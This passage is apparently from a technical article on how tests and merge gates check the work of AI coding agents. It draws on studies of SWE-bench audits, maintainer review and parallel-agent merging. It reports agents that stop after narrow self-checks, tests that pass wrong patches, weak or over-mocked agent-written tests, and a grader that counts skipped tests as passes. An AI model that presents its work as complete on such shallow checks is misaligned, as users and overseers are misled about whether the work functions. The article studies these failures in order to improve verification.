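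When two changes interfere, the search finds only the later one, although neither is faulty alone. A test of a new feature fails on every version without the feature, so it needs a different search. For the stale price, the system would keep the bulk update in place and vary the other changes. The test passes with the bulk update alone and fails once the cache is present, which shows that these two changes interfere.

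### Merge rules that keep only what passes

A system can also use its tests to choose which changes to combine. In *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization*, Li, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) had agents repair seven small programs with three modules each. In six of them, either of two neighboring modules could perform a required step, such as applying a coupon, but an error occurred if both did. Agents repaired the modules in parallel, and the researchers applied different merge rules to the same first edits.

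The simplest rule merged every edit. A stricter version kept the full merge only if it reduced the number of failing checks. The two "verified" rules first tested each edit alone on the same starting program and discarded any that did not help. One of them then applied the best group of edits in which no two could affect the same check. The other also tried merging all the remaining edits and kept whichever result was better.

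Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 made 28 runs in total. In 11 of them, the first edits conflicted, meaning that each passed the shared check alone but the two failed it together.

| Rule | Solved, with conflict | Solved, without conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Merge everything | 0 of 11 | 17 of 17 |
| Merge everything if fewer checks fail | 1 of 11 | 17 of 17 |
| Best compatible group | 11 of 11 | 17 of 17 |
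| Best compatible group or full merge | 11 of 11 | 17 of 17 |

The coupon program shows why merging every agent's changes can keep failing. It started with 21 failing checks. The pricing agent and the checkout agent each fixed their other bugs and also applied the coupon, so the first merge deducted the discount twice and left five checks failing. In the next round, both agents saw those failures and removed their copy of the discount. Nothing then applied the coupon, and five checks failed again. In the third round, both put it back. Each agent had responded sensibly to the failures, but neither could see what the other was doing.

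The second rule accepted the first merge but then rejected the double removal, because the number of failures stayed at five. That left the discount in both places. The last rule tested the two removals separately and accepted only one, because either one alone fixed the program. Under this rule, the failure count fell from 21 to 5 to 0.

The method also comes with a guarantee. Let $F(x)$ be the number of failing checks in the starting program $x$, and let $g_b$ be the reduction when edit $b$ is applied alone. If no check depends on more than one edit in a group $I$, their gains add up exactly:

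$$F(x)-F(x^{I})=\sum_{b\in I} g_b$$

Here $x^{I}$ is the program with all the edits in that group. If the modules can be sorted into *k* such groups, the groups' gains sum to the total gain, so the largest is at least $1/k$ of the total. Three modules in a row need two groups, the outer pair and the middle one, so the rule keeps at least half of the total gain. Letting groups overlap improves the guarantee for some arrangements. For five modules in a ring, the guarantee rises from 1/3 to 2/5, and the paper proves that no rule choosing among the same edits can guarantee more.

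The guarantee depends on knowing which checks involve which modules. In the shop, if no test reads a price before and after a bulk update, nothing links the cache to the bulk update, so the rule would accept both as compatible. The rule also discards edits that help only in pairs. For example, if one subagent renames a function and another updates every call to it, either edit alone breaks the program.

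The experiment favors the rules because the coordinator accepted edits using the same hidden checks that defined success, so the results show how well the rules select edits when the suite is good. The 11 conflicts come from only five programs, and a single agent with access to all three modules succeeded in all 28 runs, usually in one call. On larger programs with an older model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a version of the last rule cut the average number of failing checks from 34.4 to 6.3, while merging everything cut it to 20.0. Neither rule fully repaired any of the larger programs.

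### Comparing with a reference program

When an older or independent implementation exists to serve as a reference, the gate can run both programs on the same input and compare their output, exit codes and files. This is called differential testing. The reference supplies expected results for almost any input, so no one has to write them by hand. However, any bugs in the reference become part of the expected results, and the comparison can't check behavior that the reference lacks, such as the shop's new bulk update.

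Lyu and colleagues mention a large project in which Anthropic used this approach. Sixteen Claude agents working in parallel wrote a 100,000-line C compiler, with the established compiler GCC as the reference, and their compiler can build a Linux kernel that boots. Booting a kernel is a demanding end-to-end test because one wrongly compiled instruction can prevent it. However, it tests only the parts of C that the kernel uses. Kernel code largely avoids floating-point arithmetic, for instance, so a compiler could pass this test and still get that arithmetic wrong.

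Lyu and colleagues' study shows that the result depends on whether agents use the reference. They compared a single agent with a main agent that could delegate to subagents. On 30 random tasks from each benchmark, subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's final score from 67.7% to 70.6% on NL2Repo and from 76.2% to 77.4% on ProgramBench, at more than three times the cost. Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, so the averages are much more informative than individual scores.

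The gain was larger on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, and much of it seems to have come from checking. The researchers added a third setup, a single agent whose prompt told it to try the reference program's whole interface before writing anything. The prompt also told it to record the exact outputs and check every one before finishing.

| Model | Single agent | Gain with subagents | Gain when told to probe | Single agent's working time | Single agent's comparisons |
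|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 points | 6.7 points | 32 min | 15.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 points | 0.8 points | 19 min | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 points | −1.5 points | 67 min | 19 |

The last column is the median number of commands that ran both programs on the same input. On atlas, the database tool that GPT-5.6 Sol had abandoned at 47%, the instruction raised the score to 75%. Subagents raised it to 77%, but cost about $31 per run instead of about $4. On atlas and three other hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's subagents contributed no code to the final programs. They mostly tried out the reference program and reported what they found.

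In every case the researchers examined, the single agent stopped after its own checks had passed, but these checks were often narrow. On skeema, another database tool, the agent never tested its program against a database it could reach. It compared its program with the reference using addresses where no server existed, and both gave the same connection errors. On gittype, a typing game, the agent combined each program's normal output and error messages into one stream before comparing the two programs. It therefore missed that the reference wrote errors to the error stream while its own program wrote them to normal output. This difference alone caused 56 to 75 hidden tests to fail in each run.

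GPT-6.1 Sol checks more than GPT-5.6 Sol without being told to, and it worked twice as long before stopping. The extra instruction reduced its comparisons from 19 to 10. GPT-6 Sol stopped sooner than its predecessor and ran fewer comparisons, so the trend is not steady. Other current models also stop when they could still improve. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped on atlas at 81.7% after an hour, but reached about 91% when the researchers either kept it going for four hours or told it to probe first.

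The instruction does not reliably help. It made no improvement when the researchers ran the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in different agent software, although they tried each task only once there. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, which have no reference program, they instead told the agent to check every example in the specification. Scores fell on all four tasks, with the average for the boltons library dropping from 69.7% to 43.5%.

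Real tests helped more. For sqlparse, another library, the researchers gave agents 93 of the 461 hidden tests and scored the agents on the rest. The single agent scored 86.7%, compared with 71.5% without those tests, and using subagents no longer improved the score. This is only one task, but it suggests that a main agent should give its subagents whatever tests the project already has.

### When the main agent breaks a finished part

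Integration often requires edits to code that already works. Lyu and colleagues examined 70 runs in which subagents had written code. In seven of those runs, the main agent made a total of 12 edits to subagents' modules that were each followed by at least five hidden tests failing. In all, 197 tests stopped passing after these edits, and 108 of them never passed again.

The main agent also broke shared code, usually by adding an error check that was too strict. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol was rebuilding solar, a compiler for the Solidity programming language. The main agent added a check that rejected any text string followed by a line break. Every line that imports another file ends that way, so the compiler began to reject valid programs. The agent then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, and all passed. Across the multi-agent runs, the researchers traced 15 breaks to edits of this kind.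 In 14 of these cases, the agent ran its own tests afterward, but none used an input that the edit now rejected.

Rerunning a larger set of tests helped less than one might expect. The researchers looked at what happened after the main agent edited shared code in 12 runs:

| Check after the edit | Lost five or more tests | Lost at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: a stored set of inputs | 4% | 36% |
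| Targeted: a few handwritten inputs | 11% | 40% |
| None | 20% | 42% |

Most of the apparent advantage of broad checks in the first column comes from one task, and it nearly disappears in the second column. In 11 of the 30 periods with lasting losses, a broad check reported no difference from the reference while hidden tests were failing. Those periods account for 54% of the lost tests.

Rerunning stored inputs checks that the cases the agent already thought of still work, but an edit made during integration can break a case that nobody stored. When the researchers gave the broken solar compiler to four new sessions with empty conversations, each session wrote its own multi-line, multi-file programs, and all four hit the line-break error within 4 to 38 minutes. In the shop, the main agent should rerun the subagents' tests after merging and also try new sequences.

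### Tests that fail by chance and suites that take too long

Flaky tests can make a large test suite reject correct work most of the time. If a suite has 1,000 tests and each fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, a correct program passes the whole suite only 37% of the time ($0.999^{1000}$). Rerunning each failed test once, and accepting it if it passes, raises that to 99.9%. However, retries also hide intermittent faults. If two customers loading a page at the same moment corrupt the cache in half of all runs, a test for this catches the bug half the time without a retry and a quarter of the time with one. Running the same test repeatedly on the old version helps to distinguish flaky tests from new faults, since a new fault should appear only in the merged version.

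Sometimes the test setup is at fault. Lyu and colleagues had to rescore 42 runs because of such problems. One official test script stopped at the first failure, so a single agent scored 57.5% instead of 92.2%. In another case, the test environment lacked the test runner, so every version of a library scored zero. A one-hour limit cut off a slow group of 542 tests and reduced a score from 83.4% to 62.6%. Before starting, the researchers had run their scorer on each ProgramBench reference program and skipped three tasks that failed. A live system can similarly run its build and regression suite on the old version before any subagent starts.

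Wang and colleagues' checks can pass, fail or report a system error, which includes crashes of the test program and timeouts. After a system error, they fix the test equipment and test the same submission again. Timeouts are harder to classify because the merged program can also cause them. In one ProgramBench run, a module written by a subagent made every network call wait 30 seconds. The delay affected 91 tests, 37 of which passed when the researchers ran them individually. A gate that treated every timeout as an equipment problem would keep retesting a program that is too slow.

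Slow suites also use up the time that delegation saves. In a second experiment by Li and colleagues, agents repaired programs with 32 modules, and no edits conflicted. If checks took no time, parallel agents would finish 3.7 times as fast as a single agent. This advantage falls to 2.4 times when each round of checking takes one minute, and to 1.3 times when it takes five. Li and colleagues' verified merge rules need about twice as many full checks as merging everything. On the small programs, with five minutes per round and a limit of 15 minutes, merging everything solved 12 of 21 Haiku runs and the verified rules solved none. With one minute per round and a limit of ten minutes, the two verified rules solved 17 and 13, while merging everything solved 12.

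Geng and Neubig found a similar tradeoff on eight Python libraries. The system passed 60.2% of the tests in 3,689 seconds when the manager reviewed every round of work before merging, and 55.1% in 2,244 seconds when the engineers only checked their own work. In the main experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, four engineers took more than twice as long as one agent, partly because the system merged and tested their work one piece at a time.

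A merge queue has the same bottleneck. If the suite takes half an hour and the queue tests 20 changes one after another, the last result arrives after ten hours. Testing all 20 together takes half an hour if they pass. But if each change has an independent 5% chance of failing, the batch passes only 36% of the time. Each failed batch requires a search for the cause, and smaller batches are less likely to fail.

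Another way to save time is to run only the tests related to the changed files and leave the full suite for the final version. This requires knowing which parts of the program affect each other. In the shop, a tool that looked only at the bulk update would have no basis for selecting a test of the price cache.

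## What human-written test suites miss

Several research groups have measured how often tests written by professional developers accept wrong work or reject correct work, mostly on SWE-bench Verified and its successor, SWE-bench Pro. They take patches (sets of code changes) that agents wrote and the benchmark graded, then look for better evidence of whether each patch is correct.

### Tests written around one fix

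The hidden tests in both benchmarks come from the history of real projects. A developer fixed a bug or added a feature, wrote tests to confirm it, and submitted the code and tests together. Because the fix was already finished, the developer had no reason to write tests that would rule out other people's failed attempts. As a result, a test can be too narrow and pass wrong work, or too strict and fail a valid alternative.

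Suppose a developer had written the shop's bulk update by hand. A test that uploads a spreadsheet with one product would pass on the developer's version, but also on a version that reads only the first row. A test that calls a function named `clear_price_cache` would pass on the developer's version too, but it would fail on an equally good version that uses another name for the function.

Adding tests helps with only one of these errors. Let $A(T)$ be the set of patches that pass every test in a suite $T$. If the results don't vary from run to run, adding more tests $S$ can only shrink that set or leave it unchanged:

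$$A(T \cup S) \subseteq A(T)$$

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 33 earlier studies. They add that whether a newly rejected patch is faulty depends on what the new tests require. More tests can therefore reduce false acceptances, but reducing false rejections requires loosening or removing a test.

### A patch that passes and is wrong

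SymPy is a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Its two-dimensional points must have real coordinates, so the library checks for imaginary ones. A user reported that SymPy refused to create the point (1, 2) while automatic simplification was off, complaining of imaginary coordinates. Here are the original check, the developers' fix and a patch from an agent named CodeStory, all in simplified form:

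```python
# Original check
for c in point:
    if im(c):
        raise ValueError

# Developers' fix
for c in point:
    if im(c).is_zero is False:
        raise ValueError

# Agent's patch
for c in point:
    if evaluate and im(c):
        raise ValueError
```

The function `im` returns the imaginary part of a number. For 1, that is normally 0, which Python treats as false, so the check raises no error. With simplification off, `im(1)` stays an expression, which Python treats as true, so the check raises an error. The developers' fix raises the error only if the imaginary part is known not to be zero. The agent's patch skips the check whenever simplification is off.

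| Point | Simplification | Original | Developers' fix | Agent's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | on | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| (1, 2) | off | error (the bug) | accepts | accepts |
| (*i*, 1) | on | error | error | error |
| (*i*, 1) | off | error | error | accepts (wrong) |

None of the tests that SWE-bench Verified ran for this task covered the last case, so the benchmark counted the patch as correct. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) use this patch in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* to show how hard such faults are to see. To find this one, a reader has to compare the two patches and also look up what `im` and `is_zero` do. One extra test exposes the fault by creating the point (*i*, 1) with simplification off and checking for an error.

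### Adding generated tests

The simplest way to look for such gaps is to have a model write more tests. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the issue description, the project's files and the developers' tests. GPT-4o first found where new tests belonged and then wrote them, 61 times per task with varying randomness. The researchers ran the new tests on the reference fix (the change the developers had merged) and on the agents' accepted patches. Where the results differed, two of the researchers read the tests and patches to decide whether the original suite was at fault.

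Researchers found 26 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 accepted patches for those tasks, and 92 (15.7%) failed new tests. This percentage applies only to those 26 tasks, not to all accepted patches on the benchmark.

The researchers found the same problem in SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the original SWE-bench. One of its tasks was to make the curve-fitting function in seaborn, a plotting library, handle missing values. In the developers' test, *x* and *y* were missing from the same rows. A patch from an IBM agent dropped the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. It passed the developers' test but failed a new one in which only *x* had gaps. Worse, if one row lacks *x* and another lacks *y*, the lengths match, and the patched function fits a curve to values from different rows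 without warning.

The same audit found mistakes in how SWE-bench parses test results. Its parser extracts test names from a text log, and it misread entries that spanned two lines. In one Django log, it recorded "Regression for #9362" as a test name. After Yu and colleagues fixed the parser, 79 accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified turned out to have failed. A completion gate that searches a log for the word "ok" could misread results in the same way.

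### Comparing a patch with the reference fix

To save time, SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developer edited. Before generating any new tests, Wang, Pradel and Liu ran each project's full test suite on 877 accepted patches from three agents, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed. One failing patch changed how Django encodes session data in an older format. It passed the edited test files, but a test elsewhere in the suite showed that Django's existing decoding function could not handle the result.

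PatchDiff searches for inputs on which an agent's patch and the reference fix behave differently. It records which functions call the changed code, selects up to ten that the developers' tests call directly, and prompts a model to write tests that pass on one version and fail on the other. It runs each test 20 times on both versions to exclude flaky ones. PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those 260 had passed the full developer suite.

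The researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand, because a difference is not always a fault. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide on the other 51. One undecided patch was meant to fix a bug that kept Matplotlib, a plotting library, from saving certain figures to a file. A reloaded figure still has its drawing surface with the reference fix, but that surface is empty with the agent's patch, which is a common way to handle such objects. The bug report did not mention the drawing surface, so neither the agent nor the researchers could know whether the difference mattered.

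From these counts, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the accepted patches are wrong. The estimate counts as wrong only the patches they were sure about, so it would rise if some of the undecided ones were wrong too. It also depends on the 77 patches being typical of the 260.

Agents more often changed too much than too little. In 21 of the 77 cases, the difference came from something only the agent had changed, and in 4 it came from something the agent had left out. Extra changes accounted for 8 of the 22 wrong patches. Developers test what they meant to change, so their new tests are unlikely to cover an agent's extra edits. The old regression suite is more likely to catch them, which is a good reason to run all of it.

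### Building wrong patches for the suite to reject

A suite can also be tested against patches known to be wrong. If it accepts one, it has a gap, and the wrong patch shows where. This is a form of mutation testing, in which programmers insert small faults into a program to see whether its tests notice. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, applied it to SWE-bench Verified in four steps:

1. GPT-5 wrote tests from the issue, the reference fix and the developers' tests. It then loosened any that depended on details of the reference fix, such as an exact error message.
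2. A program worked out which nearby lines affect the changed code or depend on it, and GPT-5 added tests for lines that no test had reached.
3. GPT-5 turned the reference fix into plausible variants that still passed the original tests. Three model judgments and a majority vote decided whether each variant was equivalent to the reference fix or wrong.
4. If a wrong variant passed the new suite, GPT-5 wrote a test to reject it. If an equivalent variant failed, GPT-5 loosened the test responsible.

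The researchers ran the resulting suites on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 best agents on the leaderboard. The suites rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches, about 1%.

Most of the gain over the first step came from targeting the wrong variants. The tests from the first step alone rejected a patch on 190 tasks. Covering more lines raised the number to 198, and targeting the wrong variants raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line without checking what the line produced, so high coverage is weak evidence that a test suite is good.

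Some of the rejections are open to dispute. One task was to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database. The reference fix converts the password to text first, but the developers' test used only a text password. 25 patches that lacked the conversion failed a new test that used other types, such as whole numbers. These patches would crash on a numeric password, but the paper's summary of the request does not mention such passwords, and a maintainer might reasonably say that a password should already be text.

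The generated tests were also sometimes too strict, despite the loosening in the first and fourth steps. When the researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they found that 53 had new tests requiring behavior specific to the reference fix. They revised or removed these tests before producing the main results. Excluding those 53 tasks, the suites reject 1,683 patches instead of 2,184. The paper calls 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues note that this figure counts tasks with bad tests. The share of valid patches that the revised suites still reject is unknown.

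The results of the different methods are hard to compare because each has its own denominator:

| Method | Patches examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's generated tests | 584 accepted, on 26 weakly tested tasks | 92 wrong (15.7%) |
| All of the developers' tests | 877 accepted, from three agents | 68 wrong (7.8%) |
| PatchDiff | the same 877 | 260 behave differently (29.6%); of 77 inspected, 22 wrong, 4 right, 51 undecided |
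| SWE-ABS | 11,041 accepted, from 30 agents | 2,184 rejected (19.8%) |

These figures measure the share of accepted work that is wrong, which also depends on how good the agents are. They are not false acceptance rates as the first section defined the term, which is the share of wrong work that a check accepts. For SWE-bench Verified, roughly 10 to 20% of accepted work being wrong seems a reasonable estimate for the agents of 2024 and 2025, though the upper end relies on tests that a model wrote from the reference fix.

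Some benchmark builders now use deliberately wrong patches from the start. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a tool that turns recorded sessions between developers and agents into tasks. Few of these sessions include usable tests, so the tool writes its own and refines them against faulty versions of the solution.

### When correct work fails

The audits above start from patches that passed. OpenAI started from tasks that its models kept failing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

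- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced a particular implementation. OpenAI called these tests "narrow", although in the terms used here they are too strict.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description did not mention.
- Another 5.1% had other problems.

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows the first flaw. The request was to show type annotations in Pylint's diagrams. The developers' solution included a function named `get_annotation`, which their test file imports. A solution without a function of that name fails before any test runs, however good its diagrams are. OpenAI illustrates the second flaw with another SymPy task, in which the developers had fixed three reported bugs in one change. The task describes only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three.

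OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed if the reviewers were right. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0%, which leaves 20 tasks unsolved, so it passed at least 62 of these 82. It may have guessed the missing details or learned them in training, or some of the tasks may be less flawed than the reviewers thought.

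GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later Django release. Strict tests can therefore favor a model that has seen the developers' solution. A model working on a private program has not seen the solution, so a strict test there rejects good work.

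OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer study. Agents that could run the code, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a panel of five engineers per task counted 249 (34.1%). The flaws included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions and tests that an incomplete solution could pass.

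The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that were too weak. The engineers chose this as the main flaw for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review chose it for 4.1%. SWE-ABS suggests the problem is more widespread. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, its added tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. The two results may be compatible, because a suite can seem adequate to a reviewer and still miss an unusual case that some agent gets wrong.

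VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a smaller audit from May 2026 that measured both errors. Datacurve sampled 30 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ran ten combinations of model and settings three times on each, and had a model judge every patch. SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time and rejected correct work 24% of the time. On Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve has an interest in that comparison, and the model's verdicts on the patches may themselves be wrong.

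Still, the SWE-bench Pro rates show how overly strict tests would affect a gate. If we treat them as the two error rates from the first section, and 60 of 100 merged results are correct, the tests would accept about 46 correct results and 3 wrong ones, so 93% of accepted results would be correct. The tests would also reject 14 correct results, more than a quarter of all rejections.

### What maintainers turn down

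A patch that does what the issue asked may still not be good enough for the project's maintainers. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, tested this in a study published in March 2026. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models: GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

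The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would any other contribution, and either accepted them or requested changes. METR did not tell them which patches came from a model. The maintainers could not run the project's automated checks, but they knew the patches had passed an automated grader. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. In the main results, METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected.

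Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted about 68% of them. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over small matters. In an older study in Wu and colleagues' audit, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers reviewing each one, and were unanimous on only 118 (62%).

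METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. Adjusted merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below test scores, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest.

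Maintainers gave a main reason for each of these rejections: the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that many rejections were for basic functional faults. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its test-passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Claude models.

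When tests serve as a completion gate, only some of these rejections count as false acceptances. If the shop's owner wants prices that update correctly, a bulk update with a bug does not meet the goal, but one with clumsy variable names does. If the goal includes code that the shop's own developers will accept, both fail. METR's figure of one half therefore overstates how often tests accept work that doesn't function. It may also leave out some faulty patches, since reviewers who cannot run a patch will miss some bugs.

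METR also checked whether the tests had rejected good work. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix on only one task. OpenAI's results look far worse, but the two are hard to compare because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing and METR did not pick its patches at random.

METR acknowledges several limits to its review. It covers part of one benchmark and uses one agent program. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and current models may do better. Maintainers may have recognized the human patches, since these were already part of their projects. Above all, each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. METR therefore does not conclude that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects better prompting to fix many of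 the problems. Merge rates also appeared to rise more slowly than test scores, but the difference is insignificant if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release.

### Adding the maintainers' standards to the tests

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the question METR asked. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks some as blockers, meaning that they would refuse a patch that failed any of them. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero. Any other patch passes, and its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets.

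Ordinary tests cover behavior, and commands check that the program builds and follows the project's formatting rules. Other criteria limit which files a patch may touch and how much it may change, which addresses the extra edits that Wang, Pradel and Liu found. A model grades readability and style against the maintainer's written standards. To keep tests from being too strict, Cognition also has a model adapt the tests, or the program around them, to the names and wording the agent chose. The adapted tests then run as usual. This would have kept the tests from rejecting the Pylint solutions without `get_annotation`, but it could also let the model loosen a test that the agent's work should have failed.

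One task shows that these standards cover more than behavior. The agent must add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning that a C++ program prints. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly to the error stream, which the maintainer made a blocker. The output is identical, so no test of behavior could detect the difference. But if a developer later makes the function write to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there.

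When FrontierCode launched in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. Much stronger models have come out since. The newer version of the benchmark gives zero to runs that looked up a solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Cognition says that FrontierCode's grading is much more accurate than SWE-bench Pro's, but it describes the improvement once as 81% fewer false positives and once as 81% fewer misclassifications of any kind. Either way, the company was measuring its own product. Its method for checking the grading criteria is easier to recommend. Before a task is ready, its author looks for false acceptances by trying to get a deliberately wrong solution accepted, then looks for false rejections by writing a valid solution that differs from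 the expected one. An operator could test a completion gate the same way before agents start work.

### From single fixes to merged work

In nearly all of these tasks, one agent makes one change while no other agent is working on the program. The changes are also small. In METR's sample, the original human patches changed about 17 lines on average, and even in SWE-bench Pro, the average reference solution changes 107 lines in four files. The audits therefore don't measure how often test suites miss interference between agents' changes. Test suites probably miss interference more often than faults in a single fix, since developers wrote these tests for the change being tested. The closest parallel is the Django patch that broke session data. Its fault was a mismatch between new encoding code and an old decoding function, and only a test outside the selected files caught it.

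Errors in the parts also add up. Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that 11% of their agents' passing results are wrong. At that rate, if five subtasks each pass their own tests and the faults are independent, all five are right only 56% of the time ($0.89^5$), before counting failures caused by the parts interfering with each other. Current agents may well do better on each part, but a main agent still should not take five passing suites as evidence that the whole program works.

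A live gate also lacks tests written by people who have already made the requested change, so the percentages above probably make such a gate look more reliable than it is.

PatchDiff and SWE-ABS both need a reference fix, which the shop does not have. One older method in Wu and colleagues' audit does not need one. It runs a patched program on many inputs and checks only for crashes and memory errors. It rejected 321 of 427 patches that researchers had labeled wrong, but it would not detect a stale price, which causes no crash.

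The main agent can still adapt the idea of building wrong patches. Once the merged shop seems to work, the agent can remove the line that clears the cache after a bulk update and run the suite again. If every test still passes, the suite could not have detected stale prices, so its earlier pass was no evidence that prices were current. This only checks for faults that somebody thinks to insert, but each attempt requires little more than running the tests.

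Overly strict tests may cause more trouble after a merge than in a single fix. Suppose a subagent writes a price cache and tests it by calling an internal function. If the main agent then combines that function with a similar one, the test fails even though customers see the right prices. A test that checked the prices on the product page would still pass. When an old test fails on merged work, the main agent first has to find out whether the test checks something the owner asked for or only how one subagent wrote the code.

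## Tests that agents write for their own work

When a request asks for something new, the only tests of it are usually the ones agents wrote. In the shop, the subagent that built the bulk update also wrote its tests, and both depend on how it understood the owner's request. Suppose some cells in the price column of the spreadsheet are blank. The owner wants those prices to stay as they are, but the subagent assumes that a blank cell means zero:

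```python
def apply_row(prices, item, cell):
    price = float(cell or 0)
    if price < 0:
        raise ValueError("negative price")
    prices[item] = price

def test_number():
    prices = {"x": 100}
    apply_row(prices, "x", "80")
    assert prices["x"] == 80

def test_blank():
    prices = {"x": 100}
    apply_row(prices, "x", "")
    assert prices["x"] == 0

def test_negative():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
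        apply_row({"x": 100}, "x", "-5")
```

All three tests pass, and the shop now charges nothing for any product whose price cell was blank. If another agent corrected the code, `test_blank` would fail. An agent's own tests can catch code that does something the agent did not intend, but they are much worse at catching a misreading, because the agent bases the expected result on the same misreading.

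### Tests that check little or nothing

Some self-tests barely check the result. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests that five coding agents wrote between December 2024 and July 2025. A program searched the added lines for assertions and sorted them by strength. It counted a change as weak if the added lines had no assertion or only checked that a value existed, a condition was true, a mock object received a call, or the output matched a saved copy. Comparing a result with an expected value or checking for a particular error counted as strong. By this measure, 80.2% of the changes were weak.

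That figure probably overstates the problem, since an agent may edit a test file that already has good assertions elsewhere. In newly created files, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Even a test without assertions fails if the code it runs crashes. But the program that classified the assertions checked only their form, so it would count `test_blank` as strong.

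Tests can also miss faults when they replace real components with stand-ins, known as mocks. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) studied 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 projects. Agents added mocks in 36% of their commits that changed tests, compared with 26% for other commits that changed tests. The researchers identified mocks by searching the code for words such as "mock" and "fake", so these figures don't measure whether the mocks were appropriate. Mocking a payment service is usually sensible, but if the bulk-update subagent mocks the database and asserts only that its code called `db.update`, the test passes even if the cache is stale.

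A check can also be unable to fail. *VerifierBench* audited the grading programs of 267 existing benchmark tasks before using them, and dropped 45 tasks with confirmed defects. In 35 of those, all from Terminal-Bench, the program that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes, so a suite that skipped every test would look like a complete success. An agent's own script for summarizing test results could have the same defect.

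### Tests that cover the wrong behavior

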